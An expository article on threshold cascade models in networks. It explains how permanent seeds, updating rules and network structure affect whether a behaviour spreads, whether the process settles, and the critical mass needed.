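# Threshold cascades with and without permanent adopters: how a fixed set of seeds changes which behaviours spread

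## The coordination game, the threshold and the rules for updating

In a threshold cascade, a behaviour spreads through a network as each person adopts it once enough of their contacts have. Social scientists use threshold cascades to model the spread of new technologies, social norms, strikes, riots and political protest. The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the best-known early version in 1978, for a crowd in which everyone can see what everyone else is doing. Later versions place people, called "agents", on a network where each responds only to a few neighbours, such as friends, colleagues or suppliers.

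If every agent waits for its neighbours to adopt a new behaviour, nobody adopts it, so modellers usually add a small group of "seeds", agents who play the new behaviour at the start for reasons outside the payoffs. Many modellers also have the seeds play it for ever, whatever their payoffs. This assumption is sometimes only a convenience, but it can change whether the process settles, where it settles, and which behaviours can win. Anyone studying whether a stubborn minority can move a whole population, and whether the change lasts once the minority stops, therefore has to know how much the answer depends on this assumption.

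### From payoffs to a threshold

Take a single agent who must choose between an old behaviour, A, and a new one, B. Feng and de Raaij (2026), in *Cascade Models*, their notes on a Harvard lecture, use the example of two messaging services, where two friends can message each other only if both use the same one. The agent makes one choice and lives with it in every relationship. With each neighbour it plays a coordination game, which is a game in which each player does better by matching what the other does. The agent's payoff from one neighbour looks like this, with x and y both above zero:

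| | Neighbour plays B | Neighbour plays A |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays B | x | 0 |
| Agent plays A | 0 | y |

The agent's total payoff is the sum over all its neighbours. Suppose it has d neighbours and a share p of them play B. Then B pays p·d·x in total and A pays (1 − p)·d·y. B is at least as good as A when

p·d·x ≥ (1 − p)·d·y.

The number of neighbours, d, cancels. What remains is p·(x + y) ≥ y, or

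p ≥ y/(x + y).

The right-hand side is the threshold, q. If at least a share q of an agent's neighbours play B, B is its best response, the option with the highest payoff given what its neighbours are doing now.

Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, give an example in which matching on the new behaviour, B, has a payoff of 3 and matching on the old one, A, has a payoff of 2, so the threshold q is 2/5. An agent with three neighbours switches to B if two of them play it, because B then yields 6 and A yields 2. If only one plays B, the agent keeps A, which yields 4 against 3 for B. Raising the payoff for matching on B to 4 lowers the threshold to 1/3. In their example network of 17 agents, this change restarts a stalled cascade, which then reaches everyone.

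Mismatches need not pay zero. Write u(B, A) for the payoff from playing B against a neighbour who plays A, and so on. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, gives the general formula:

q = [u(A, A) − u(B, A)] / ([u(A, A) − u(B, A)] + [u(B, B) − u(A, B)]).

The numerator is what an agent loses by playing B against a neighbour on A. The other bracket in the denominator is what it loses by playing A against a neighbour on B. In *Dynamics of diffusion on monoplex and multiplex networks* (2021), for instance, keeping the old behaviour always gives a payoff of 0, while adopting the new one gives g if the other player also adopts it and −c if not. Morris's formula then gives q = c/(g + c). Two games with the same q produce the same best responses, so for most purposes q is all one needs to know about the payoffs. When q is at most one half, B is a best response for an agent with half its neighbours on B,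 and game theorists call B "risk-dominant". In the simple table, this means that x is at least as large as y.

The table covers only the part of influence that Easley and Kleinberg call direct benefits, such as the benefit of owning a fax machine when one's friends own one. They treat information as a separate kind of influence. When Ryan and Gross interviewed Iowa farmers about hybrid seed corn, they found that most had first heard of it from salesmen but were convinced by their neighbours' experience. Those farmers were learning from their neighbours whether the corn was any good. This wasn't coordination, because the corn would have grown just as well if no one else had planted it.

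An equilibrium is a state in which every agent is playing a best response. The all-A and all-B states are always equilibria. Some networks also have equilibria in which the two behaviours coexist. A cascade that converts a whole population moves it from the all-A equilibrium to the all-B one.

The model also needs a rule for what an agent does when A and B give the same payoff. With payoffs of 4 and 2, for example, an agent with one neighbour in three on B gets 4 either way. Morris breaks ties in favour of B, as do Easley and Kleinberg. Lelarge (2010), in *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks*, breaks them in favour of A, while in *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) an indifferent agent keeps its current behaviour. Morris points out that the choice of rule matters only at special values of q, since an agent with few neighbours can see only a few different shares.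 At those values it can matter a lot. On a long line of agents with q exactly one half, one neighbour on B is enough to convert an agent if ties go to B, but not if they go to A.

### Three rules for updating

The threshold determines an agent's best response at a given moment, but not which agents get to update. Let X(t) be the set of agents playing B at time t, and let R(X) be the set of agents with at least a share q of their neighbours in X, so that ties go to B. R(X(t)) is then the set of agents for whom B is a best response at time t. Let S be the set of seeds.

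In the unseeded process some agents start with B, and from then on every agent plays best responses, including the ones who started with B:

X(t+1) = R(X(t))

In the seeded process the seeds play B for ever. All other agents play best responses and may switch in either direction:

X(t+1) = S ∪ R(X(t))

Under permanent adoption no agent, seed or not, ever leaves B once it has taken it up:

X(t+1) = X(t) ∪ R(X(t))

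These also have other names. Feng and de Raaij call a cascade in which nobody switches back "progressive". Lelarge contrasts the "permanent adoption model" with a "non-monotonic" one in which the initial adopters also play best responses.

Permanent adoption is a reasonable description of some behaviours but not others. Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024), in *Network Threshold Games*, give vaccination and learning a language as choices that people can't undo, and joining a standing ovation or using collaborative software as choices that they can. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, object that most earlier analyses let each agent switch only once, although people change their opinions back and forth all the time.

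Rendsvig (2017), in *Diffusion, Influence and Best-Response Dynamics in Networks*, compares a growing rule, under which adoption is permanent, with a best-response rule. The best-response rule is the unseeded process, except that indifferent agents keep their current behaviour. In an example with five agents and a threshold of one quarter, the agents' behaviour eventually stops changing under the growing rule but cycles under the best-response rule. Rendsvig explains the difference by saying that the growing rule amounts to best-response play with ties going to B, plus the assumption of a "(possibly irrational) 'seed' of agents always playing B".

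Rendsvig lists every rule that specifies whether an agent plays B, plays A or carries on as before when its share of neighbours on B is above, exactly at or below the threshold q. There are 27 such rules. Three of them are best-response play, and they differ only in how they handle a tie. A best-response rule becomes a rule for permanent adoption if an agent below its threshold carries on as before instead of playing A. This change applies to every agent, so on its face it has nothing to do with a few exceptional agents.

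Permanent adoption is equivalent to best-response play with seeds if the seeds are the only agents on B at the start. In that case the number of neighbours an agent has on B never falls, so agents who adopt B later never want to go back. Likewise, in *Dynamics of diffusion on monoplex and multiplex networks*, the seeds never revert by assumption and the other adopters never revert because they have no incentive to. If anyone else starts on B, the seeded process and permanent adoption can differ.

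### Four agents on a path

A row of four agents, s–a–b–c, is enough to show this. The payoffs are x = 2 and y = 3, so q = 0.6. The end agents, s and c, have one neighbour each and copy it. The middle agents, a and b, have two neighbours each, and one out of two is 0.5, which is below q, so they play B only when both neighbours do. Agents s and b start with B, and all four agents revise at the same time.

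| Rule | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent adoption | s, b | s, a, b, c | s, a, b, c | s, a, b, c |
| Seeded process, s the only seed | s, b | s, a, c | s, b | s, a, c |
| Unseeded process | s, b | a, c | s, b | a, c |

(Each cell lists the agents who play B at that time.)

Under permanent adoption, a adopts B because both its neighbours are on B, c copies b, and everyone is on B after one round. Now suppose that only s is a seed, and that b starts on B but can switch back, like someone whose free trial has just run out. At time 1, a and c adopt B as before, but b switches to A because both its neighbours were on A. At time 2, b returns to B because a and c were both on B at time 1, while a and c return to A because b had switched. These three agents keep alternating forever. With no seeds, s alternates too, and the two halves of the population swap behaviours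 every round.

If both s and b were seeds, the seeded process would reach all-B in one round, just like permanent adoption. If s were the only agent on B at the start, B would not spread under any of the rules, since a would have only half its neighbours on B. In the seeded process, s would then remain the only agent on B, next to a neighbour on A. That state is a resting point but not an equilibrium of the game. Lelarge likewise notes that the final state under permanent adoption need not be an equilibrium, because the seed does not play best responses. Lelarge also gives a larger example, with q = 1/3, in which a single player converts a whole network under permanent adoption. When that player is free to revert, play alternates between a state with only that player on B and a state with only two of its neighbours on B.

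Some of this is an artefact of synchronous updating, in which all agents revise at the same moment. Each agent on the path keeps responding to a state that its neighbours are about to leave. Adam and colleagues prove that synchronous best response on any finite network ends either in a fixed state or in alternation between two states, so the path is the worst case.

In *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (2021) and in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, agents revise one at a time instead. On the path with no seeds, this removes the swing, but the outcome now depends on the order of revision. If a moves first and c second, both adopt B, and nobody wants to leave it afterwards. If s moves first and b second, both drop B, and everyone stays on A. Morris shows that the timing of revisions doesn't affect whether B can spread from some finite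 group through an infinite network, except when q equals the critical value.

### Why an agent might always play B

The seeded rule specifies which agents are in the set S but not why they are there. Adam and colleagues give each agent a whole-number threshold, the number of neighbours who must play B for the agent to play B. An agent with threshold zero always plays B, and an agent whose threshold exceeds its number of neighbours never does. A seed is therefore an ordinary agent with threshold zero, so any theorem that allows a different threshold for each agent, such as the one about two-state swings, also covers the seeded process.

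But there are quite different reasons why an agent might have a threshold of zero, and they have different consequences later on.

The agent may simply like B. Easley and Kleinberg suppose that the initial adopters switched because they believed the new behaviour was better. Langtry and colleagues build this preference into the payoffs, so the seeds are the agents who prefer B even when no neighbour plays it. The "stubborn agents" in *Network games with heterogeneous players* are also of this kind. Such agents are playing a best response to their own payoffs, and they look irrational only if one assumes that everyone has the same payoffs. They can be expected to keep playing B as long as their tastes don't change.

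An agent may also stick to a behaviour because somebody pays it or orders it to. In Lelarge's marketing example, the seeds are the fraction of consumers to whom a firm advertises. In *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026), a policymaker seeking change may deliberately create a "committed minority", a fraction of the population that always plays one behaviour, or the minority may emerge naturally. Payments and orders tend to end, though, and Langtry and colleagues note that agents who became seeds through an outside push may not want to continue, and that it is then unclear where best-response play will lead.

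Spencer (2015), in *Sticky Seeding in Discrete-Time Reversible-Threshold Networks*, models a planner who forces some agents to play B, either for a set number of rounds or until B stops growing. Afterwards those agents update like everyone else. On the four-agent path, suppose the planner picks s and b. If the planner forces them at time 0 only, the agents keep switching between A and B forever, as in the unseeded process. If the planner forces them at times 0 and 1, everyone is on B by time 1, and all four agents choose to stay there from then on. If the planner forces s alone, B does not last, however long the forcing continues, because everyone else stays on A and s goes back to A as soon as it is free to choose.

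An agent may also play B by mistake. Morris discusses models, due to Blume and Ellison, in which "mutations" occasionally make players choose something other than a best response. A single mistake only supplies a starting state for the unseeded process. It doesn't create a lasting seed, because the agent corrects it at the next revision unless enough of its neighbours have switched by then. In these models, if mistakes are rare but never stop, most players play the risk-dominant behaviour most of the time in the long run.

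Finally, an agent may play B against its immediate interest as a calculated move. Suppose two linked agents both play A, with x = 3 and y = 2. Neither wants to switch alone, since its payoff would drop to 0. But if one moves to B and stays there, the other's best response is to follow, and both then earn 3 instead of 2. A far-sighted agent will accept a payoff of 0 for a round or two to get there.

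Langtry and colleagues prove more generally that forward-looking agents who choose one after another, in any order, end up in the equilibrium with the most adopters, provided that each agent strictly gains whenever a neighbour adopts. The simple payoff table doesn't satisfy this condition, because an agent playing A loses y when a neighbour leaves A, and the example works only because x is larger than y. With x = 2 and y = 3, a forward-looking agent would not adopt B, whereas an agent who was paid to play B, or who just liked it, still would. A strategic seed also has no reason to remain a seed permanently. Once the other agent has followed, B is an ordinary best response for both, and if the other agent never follows, the first mover will sooner or later go back to A.

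## Why fixed seeds make a cascade grow and stop

The four-agent path can cycle forever even with a seed at one end, because another agent also starts on B. If only the seeds start on B, the cascade never shrinks, stops after a limited number of rounds, and ends with the same adopters whatever order the agents revise in. The short proof uses a single property of coordination games, so it is easy to see when the result fails to hold.

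### Why adopters only accumulate

In a coordination game, more adopters never make B less attractive. Suppose B is a best response for some agent when the agents in a set X play it. If a few more agents join X, the share of that agent's neighbours on B can rise or stay the same, but it can't fall, so B is still a best response. In symbols, where X ⊆ Y means that every member of X is also in Y:

if X ⊆ Y, then R(X) ⊆ R(Y).

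Game theorists call games with this property "supermodular". The seeds play B permanently and everyone else starts on A, so X(0) = S.

1. In the first round, X(1) = S ∪ R(S). This set contains S, so the first round can only add adopters.
2. Suppose that some round only added adopters, so that X(t−1) ⊆ X(t). Then R(X(t−1)) ⊆ R(X(t)). Adding the seeds to both sides gives X(t) ⊆ X(t+1), so the next round only adds adopters too. Since the first round only added adopters, every later round does the same.
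3. A round that changes anything adds at least one agent, and there are only n − |S| agents to add, where n is the size of the population and |S| the number of seeds. Once a round adds nobody, the next round starts from the same state and adds nobody either. The process therefore stops within n − |S| rounds.

On some networks, the cascade takes all of those rounds. If n agents are in a row with one seed at the end, q is one half, and ties go to B, each round converts exactly one more agent, so the cascade takes n − 1 rounds.

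Fixing the seeds matters in step 1. If they could revert, the first round would give R(S) instead of S ∪ R(S). R(S) might not include all the original adopters, and step 2 would then have no starting point.

Step 2 also proves that the seeded process and permanent adoption have the same adopters here in every round. Any non-seed in X(t) was in R(X(t−1)), and R(X(t−1)) ⊆ R(X(t)), so it would choose B again even if it could switch back.

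The order of revision doesn't matter either. The final set of adopters, F, is the same whether agents revise one at a time or in batches, in any order, as long as nobody waits forever for a turn. No agent outside F ever adopts, because the first to do so would need at least a share q of its neighbours to be adopters in F, and would then belong to F itself. No adopter ever leaves B, since the number of its neighbours on B never falls. Everyone in F eventually adopts. Agents who join in round 1 of the synchronous process need only the seeds, so they adopt at their first turn. Those who join in round 2 need only the seeds and the round-1 agents, so they adopt by their first turn after those agents have adopted, and the same reasoning applies to each later round.

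Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, proves that in two-action supermodular games where agents may switch from A to B but not back, the order in which they switch does not affect the outcome. An agent who becomes willing to adopt stays willing, because further adoption by others never makes B less attractive. Agents who adopt during a cascade from seeds never want to switch back, so the ban makes no difference there.

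By the same reasoning, adding seeds can't shrink the final set. *Controlling a Social Network of Individuals with Coevolving Actions and Opinions* (2025) extends both results to agents who have an opinion as well as an action. If a controller fixes some agents' actions or opinions and everyone else starts at the lowest value of both, actions and opinions only rise until they settle. Controlling more agents never lowers anyone's action or opinion.

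### Where the cascade stops

When the cascade stops, every agent still on A has less than a share q of its neighbours in F, or it would have adopted. The agents left on A therefore form a cohesive group, in which each member has more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group.

Conversely, a group with no seeds stays on A permanently if each member has more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group. The first member to adopt would need at least a share q of its neighbours outside the group, and no member has that many.

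The agents still on A when the cascade stops are exactly the largest seed-free group whose members each have more than 1 − q of their neighbours inside the group. Enlarging a group never lowers a member's share of neighbours inside it, so merging two such groups produces another, and there is always a single largest one.

The idea comes from Morris, who stated it for infinite populations. *Diffusion in Networks*, a set of University at Albany course slides, gives the version for finite networks, in which such groups are the only obstacles to a complete cascade. If agents have different thresholds, each member's own threshold replaces q. The slides also note that two members of a "cohesive" group may have little in common, and that the whole population always counts as a cohesive group, since everybody has all their neighbours inside it.

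Here is an example with eight agents, two of them seeds, and q = 2/5.

| Agent | Neighbours | Share on B at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | s₁, s₂, b | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| b | s₂, a, c | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| c | b, d, e | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| d | c, e, f | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | c, d, f | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f | d, e | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1 only a adopts. This lifts b over the threshold, and b adopts in round 2. Agent c then has one neighbour in three on B, which is below the threshold of 2/5, so the cascade stops with s₁, s₂, a and b on B. The cascade takes two of the six rounds that the bound allows. The shares in each row never fall, as the monotonicity result implies. If b had its turn before a, b would stay on A until its next turn after a had adopted, and the final set would be the same.

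Agents c, d, e and f together stop the cascade. Agent c has 2/3 of its neighbours inside this group and the others have all of theirs, so each member's share is more than 1 − q = 3/5. If q falls to 1/3, then 1 − q rises to 2/3 and c's share no longer exceeds it, so c adopts B, and everyone is on B after four rounds.

A third seed inside the group can also complete the cascade, depending on which node it is. If d is a seed and q is still 2/5, f adopts in round 1, e in round 2 and c last, in round 3. If c is the seed instead, d and e each have only one of their three neighbours on B, which is below q, so d, e and f form a smaller cohesive group that does not adopt.

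### What the guarantee needs

The proof needs a first round that only adds adopters. If a non-seed starts on B with less than a share q of its neighbours on B, it drops B in the first round, as b does on the four-agent path, and the induction cannot start. If every non-seed who starts on B has at least a share q of its neighbours on B, the first round removes nobody and the rest of the proof holds. Similarly, if the first round only removes adopters, every later round only removes them too. The difficult cases are those where some agents adopt B in the first round and others drop it.

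In these mixed cases the outcome can depend on the order in which players revise, as an example from Neary shows. Six players have the links 1–6, 6–2, 2–3, 2–4 and 4–5, and each prefers B when more than 60% of its neighbours play it. Players revise one at a time. Players 2, 4, 5 and 6 start on B, and there are no seeds. Players 1 and 3 then want to adopt B, and player 6 wants to abandon it.

- If 1 moves first, 6 has both neighbours on B and stays. Then 3 adopts and everyone is on B.
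- If 6 moves first and 3 second, nobody wants to move any more. Players 2, 3, 4 and 5 stay on B, and 1 and 6 stay on A.
- If 6 moves first and 2 second, 4 and then 5 leave as well, and everyone is on A.

For games in which agents are never indifferent, Neary also shows how to find the equilibria with the fewest and the most adopters that can be reached from any start. If only the agents who want to leave B revise first, until nobody else wants to, and then only those who want to adopt it, they reach the equilibrium with the fewest adopters. Reversing the two phases gives the one with the most. Every other equilibrium that the agents can reach lies between these two, and as agents revise, the range can narrow but never widen. When only the seeds start on B, nobody ever wants to leave, so both procedures end at F, which is then the only equilibrium the agents can reach.

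The seeds must also keep the same behaviour, or the cascade may never stop. In one example in *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, seven agents revise their behaviour one at a time in random order, and an outside influence pushes agent 1 towards A or B. If the push is too weak to outweigh agent 1's three neighbours combined, the population settles on all-A or all-B. If the push can outweigh them in both directions, agent 1 is in effect a seed for A at some times and for B at others, and whoever controls the push can keep the population swinging between all-A and all-B for ever.

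Population size matters less. On an infinite line with one seed and q = 1/2, the cascade never stops, but it still only grows, so each agent changes at most once.

The guarantee fails when agents prefer to differ from their neighbours, as drivers do when they pick the emptier road. Under this anti-coordination, each new adopter makes B less attractive to its neighbours, which reverses the property that the proof relies on. An example is a row of three agents, s–u–v, where s is a seed for B. Agents u and v each get a payoff of 2 from a neighbour on A when they play B, 1 from a neighbour on B when they play A, and 0 from a neighbour they match. When u and v are both on A, both prefer B, and once both have switched, both prefer A. If they revise at the same moment, they alternate for ever, even though the seed never changes and everyone else started on A.

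If u and v take turns, the process settles. Whichever moves first adopts, and the other stays on A. So in this example, anti-coordination removes both the guarantee that the process stops and the guarantee that the order of moves doesn't affect the outcome. Some networks mix coordination and anti-coordination links. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (2025) gives a condition on such networks, called "indecomposability", under which some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium from every starting state.

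### Cycles when nobody is a seed

For the unseeded process, Morris gives an example of a cascade that never settles. Players are arranged on an infinite line, and odd-numbered players start with B while even-numbered players start with A. Both of each player's neighbours play the other behaviour, so everyone switches, and in the next round everyone switches back. The threshold makes no difference, because a player's two neighbours always play the same behaviour as each other. The same happens on a ring with an even number of players.

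On a finite undirected network, where influence runs both ways, the process always ends in either a fixed state or a two-state cycle like this one. Goles and Olivos proved this in 1981, and Adam and colleagues later proved it by a different route. They also show that the process gets there within c·n² rounds, where c is the same constant for every network, and within n rounds if the network is a tree or an even-length ring.

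The reason is easiest to see by starting with agents who revise one at a time.

### A potential function for agents who take turns

Give each link between two agents on B a weight of x, which is what each of them earns from it. Give each link between two agents on A a weight of y, and each mismatched link a weight of zero. Let Φ be the total:

Φ = x·(number of B–B links) + y·(number of A–A links).

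Suppose an agent with r neighbours on B and d − r on A switches from A to B. It gains r matching links worth x each and loses d − r matching links worth y each, so Φ changes by x·r − y·(d − r). The agent's own payoff changes by the same amount, and the same is true of switches from B to A. Game theorists call a quantity with this property a "potential function". Φ therefore rises whenever an agent switches to a strictly better option. It can take only finitely many values on a finite network, so it can't rise for ever. Switches at a tie leave Φ unchanged, but if ties go to B, each of these switches adds an adopter, so they can't go on for ever either. The process must therefore stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium, where no agent wants to switch.

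This argument holds with or without seeds, because seeds never move and Φ rises whenever anyone else moves. One-at-a-time updating therefore settles from any start, though not necessarily where Φ is highest. On the four-agent path, for example, Φ starts at 0 and can end at 6, with everyone on B, or at 9, with everyone on A.

A small change to Φ gives a bound on the number of switches. Dividing Φ by x + y and dropping a constant leaves the number of B–B links minus the sum of q·d over all agents on B, where d is an agent's number of neighbours. An agent adopts when at least k of its neighbours play B, where k is q·d rounded up to a whole number, so putting k − ½ in place of q·d doesn't change anyone's behaviour:

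Ψ = (number of B–B links) − (sum of k − ½ over all non-seeds on B).

Every switch raises Ψ by at least ½, because an agent who adopts B has at least k neighbours on B and an agent who leaves B has at most k − 1. If the network has m links, Ψ stays between −2m and m, so there can be at most 6m switches. Since m is less than n²/2, this is at most of order n². But if the seeds are fixed on B and everyone else starts on A, there are at most n − |S| switches, because nobody switches twice.

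Synchronous play needs one more step, which is to make a left copy and a right copy of every agent and link the left copy of i to the right copy of j whenever i and j are neighbours in the original network. The right copies start with the original agents' behaviour at time 0, and the left copies with that at time 1. All the right copies then revise, followed by all the left copies, and the two sides keep alternating. The right copies go through the original population's behaviour at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the left copies at times 1, 3, 5 and so on.

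No two copies on the same side are neighbours, so the result is the same whether the copies on one side revise all at once or one after another, and the potential argument applies. Both sides therefore stop changing eventually. The doubled network has 2m links, so this takes at most about 12m rounds, which is again of order n². The original population then stays fixed if the two sides have settled on the same pattern of behaviour, and otherwise alternates between the two patterns forever.

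Adam and colleagues use the same doubled network but finish the proof by attaching three-agent branches to agents until every agent follows the majority of an odd number of neighbours, and then counting links.

Other work extends the two-state result beyond the basic game. *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (2011) allows each agent one threshold for taking up B and another for giving it up, which suits habits such as smoking. *An energy function and its application to the periodic behavior of k-reversible processes* (2013) studies agents who switch whenever at least k neighbours play the other behaviour. It bounds the time to settle by a multiple of n times the largest number of neighbours any agent has, or by a multiple of n·k for trees. The result also holds under anti-coordination, as Adam and colleagues and *Dynamical Stability of Threshold Networks over Undirected Signed Graphs* (2023)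 show. This fits the row s–u–v, where the agents alternated between two states. A potential function requires the two agents on a link to give it equal weight, but it doesn't require them to prefer matching.

The order in which agents revise matters more without fixed seeds. *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (2015) reviews the results for agents who follow the majority of their neighbours. Suppose the modeller divides these agents into blocks that take turns in a fixed order, with everyone in a block revising together. Then for any period, some network cycles with that period, and some cycle lengths grow faster than any power of the number of agents. Fixed seeds, with everyone else starting on A, would rule out these cycles because the final set then doesn't depend on the order of revision.

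So a cascade does not always need seeds to converge. On an undirected network, agents who revise one at a time always settle without them. Agents who each revise with some fixed probability below one in every round also settle eventually, because there is always a chance that they will move one at a time for long enough to do so. Without seeds, a cascade can fail to settle only when agents revise in step, either all together or in fixed blocks, which real people rarely do.

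The seeds make the outcome predictable. Without them, the process may have a huge number of possible stopping states. Adam and colleagues find that on a ring of n agents the number of fixed states can be as low as 2 or as high as 2^(n/3) or more, depending on the thresholds, and that counting them on a general network is computationally intractable. A seeded cascade from all-A stops at one particular state, which can be found by running the process for at most n − |S| rounds.

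### When influence runs one way

The results without seeds that use a potential function all assume that if one agent responds to another, the other responds back. Morris calls this a substantive assumption, and it's false for many real networks. People follow celebrities who don't follow them, and small firms adopt the standards of large customers who hardly notice them.

Suppose three agents form a ring in which agent 2 copies agent 1, agent 3 copies agent 2, and agent 1 copies agent 3. Only agent 1 starts on B. If all three revise together, B moves one place round the ring each round and returns to agent 1 after three rounds. A ring of n agents gives a cycle of length n, so cycles are no longer limited to two states.

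The ring can also cycle when agents take turns. From the same start, if the agents revise in the order 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, each revision is a switch to a strictly better behaviour, and the sixth returns the ring to its original state. No potential function can exist here, because a quantity that rises with every improving switch can't return to its starting value.

*Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* proves that threshold play still reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 on any directed network when agents revise one at a time in random order and the thresholds stay constant. The proof uses supermodularity instead of a potential function. From any state, agents can leave B until no one else wants to, and then agents can adopt B until no one else wants to. These adoptions can't make anyone want to leave B again, so the process reaches an equilibrium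 in at most 2n switches. Agents revising in random order will eventually follow such a path. In the ring of three, for example, if agent 1 moves first, everyone is immediately on A.

The guarantee for fixed seeds still holds when links are one-way, because the monotonicity proof doesn't assume two-way links. If agent 1 in the ring is a seed, agent 2 adopts in round 1, agent 3 adopts in round 2, and the cycling stops.

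## Which behaviours a small group of permanent seeds can spread

A cascade from permanent seeds always stops, but it may stop after one step or only once everyone has joined. How far it spreads depends on the threshold, the network and the number of seeds.

### When everyone sees everyone

In the simplest population, each person responds equally to everyone else, so there is no network structure. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people milling around a square where a riot might start. A person's threshold is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

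If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter. Granovetter notes that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

One permanent seed is enough to make the whole second crowd riot. Suppose a 101st person joins and riots whatever the others do. The seed and the instigator make two rioters, so both people with threshold 2 join in, followed by everyone else. If the seed then goes home, the riot continues, because each of the other 100 still sees 99 people rioting and nobody has a threshold above 99.

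Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general condition for a riot to reach everyone. For every number L from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. The altered crowd fails this condition at L = 1, since only the instigator has a threshold of 1 or less. Each added seed raises the number of people with a threshold of L or less by one for every L, so the riot would need two seeds to get past two missing thresholds in a row.

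Randomly drawn crowds often have gaps in their thresholds that stop a riot early. Granovetter considers crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large city where all thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common. In just over half of these crowds, at most one person riots. By the same kind of calculation, adding one permanent seed to each crowd cuts the chance that at most one of the 100 joins in to about 23%.

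In a large population it is easier to work with shares than with head counts. Let F(x) be the share of non-seeds whose threshold is at most x. Without seeds, Granovetter's rule is that the share on B in the next round is F of the share on B now. If a share p of the population are permanent seeds, the rule becomes

r(t+1) = p + (1 − p)·F(r(t)).

Everyone except the seeds starts on A, so the share on B climbs from p until it reaches the smallest x that solves

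x = p + (1 − p)·F(x).

If all non-seeds have the same threshold q, F(x) is 0 below q and 1 from q upwards, so the seeds convert everyone if they make up at least a share q of the population, and no one otherwise. If q is one half, at least half the population would have to be seeds for the behaviour to spread.

When thresholds vary, far fewer seeds can be enough. Take F(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which describes thresholds spread smoothly between 0 and 1, with an average of one half and few people near either end. Solving the condition for p gives

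p = [x − F(x)] / [1 − F(x)] = x(1 − 2x) / [(1 − x)(1 + 2x)].

Let u = x(1 − 2x). The denominator is then 1 + u, so p = u/(1 + u). Between x = 0 and x = ½, u is largest at x = ¼, where it equals 1/8, so p is never more than 1/9 there. If the seed share is larger than 1/9, the condition has no solution below x = 1, and everyone ends up on B. If it is smaller, the cascade stops early; with 10% seeds, for example, it stops when one sixth of the population is on B. Raising the seeds from 10% to 12% therefore raises the final share of adopters from 17% to 100%.

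The average threshold is one half in both cases, but the critical mass falls from 50% to 11%, because people with low thresholds adopt early and then count towards other people's thresholds, as seeds do. Granovetter finds that the distribution of thresholds also matters when there are no seeds. In a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the standard deviation grows to 12.2, and then jumps to nearly 100. With a standard deviation of 10, about one person riots without seeds, but the formula above gives a critical mass of just under 4%.

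Occasional mistakes can also carry a crowd past a gap in its thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko simulated Granovetter's crowds at the critical standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, only a quarter of the crowds rioted in full. When people sometimes joined or left by mistake, at an average error rate of 3%, every crowd rioted in full, usually within 25 rounds. Errors helped much less in crowds of 10, where fewer people could make a useful mistake. So seeing a crowd tip is weak evidence that a committed group tipped it.

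Granovetter also simulated crowds in which people give more weight to friends than to strangers. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 then usually ended with a single rioter. Who sees whom can therefore matter as much as the thresholds.

### How far a finite group can reach through a network

Morris works with an infinite network in which each agent has a limited number of neighbours. There, any finite group is a vanishingly small part of the population. The contagion threshold is the largest q at which some finite group can spread B to everyone. It is the same whether or not the members of that group are free to go back to A, for reasons that the next section explains. Morris calculates it for several networks:

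| Network | Neighbours per agent | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 |
| Square grid | 4 | 1/4 |
| Square grid with diagonal links | 8 | 3/8 |
| Line of groups of m agents, all linked within a group, each also linked to one agent in each adjacent group | m + 1 | 1/(m + 1) |
| Hierarchy in which everyone has m subordinates and one superior (except the person at the top) | m + 1 | 1/(m + 1) |

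(In the hierarchy, m is at least 2.)

If nobody has more than d neighbours and q is at most 1/d, one neighbour using B is enough to convert anyone, so B spreads everywhere from a single permanent seed. Showing that B fails to spread everywhere at a higher q is harder.

On the square grid, the seeds fit inside a rectangle, and each agent outside it has at most one neighbour inside. If q is above 1/4, an agent needs at least two neighbours on B to adopt, so nobody outside the rectangle can be the first to do so. With diagonal links, an agent just outside the rectangle can have three of its eight neighbours inside, so the limit on q is 3/8 instead. In the hierarchy, any finite group of seeds leaves some branches with no seeds. The agent at the top of such a branch has only one neighbour outside it, its superior, and if q is above 1/(m + 1), that one neighbour is not enough to make it adopt.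 The agents outside the rectangle, or inside a branch with no seeds, form a cohesive group that blocks B, as in the finite networks of the previous section.

More neighbours can make it easier for B to spread. Moving from four neighbours to eight on the grid raises the contagion threshold, because each diagonal neighbour is also linked to two of the agent's original four neighbours. An agent at the edge of the adopting region therefore has several adopting neighbours. If agents on a grid respond to everyone within a given distance, the threshold approaches one half as that distance grows.

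Morris proves that the threshold is close to one half whenever two conditions hold. The first is that the number of people within k steps of an agent grows more slowly than exponentially in k. The second is that agents far from the starting group all have roughly the same share of their neighbours on the side nearer to it. Intuitively, a behaviour that initially spreads fast reaches people who interact little with one another and so can't reinforce each other's choices. The hierarchy fails the growth condition, and the plain square grid fails the uniformity condition.

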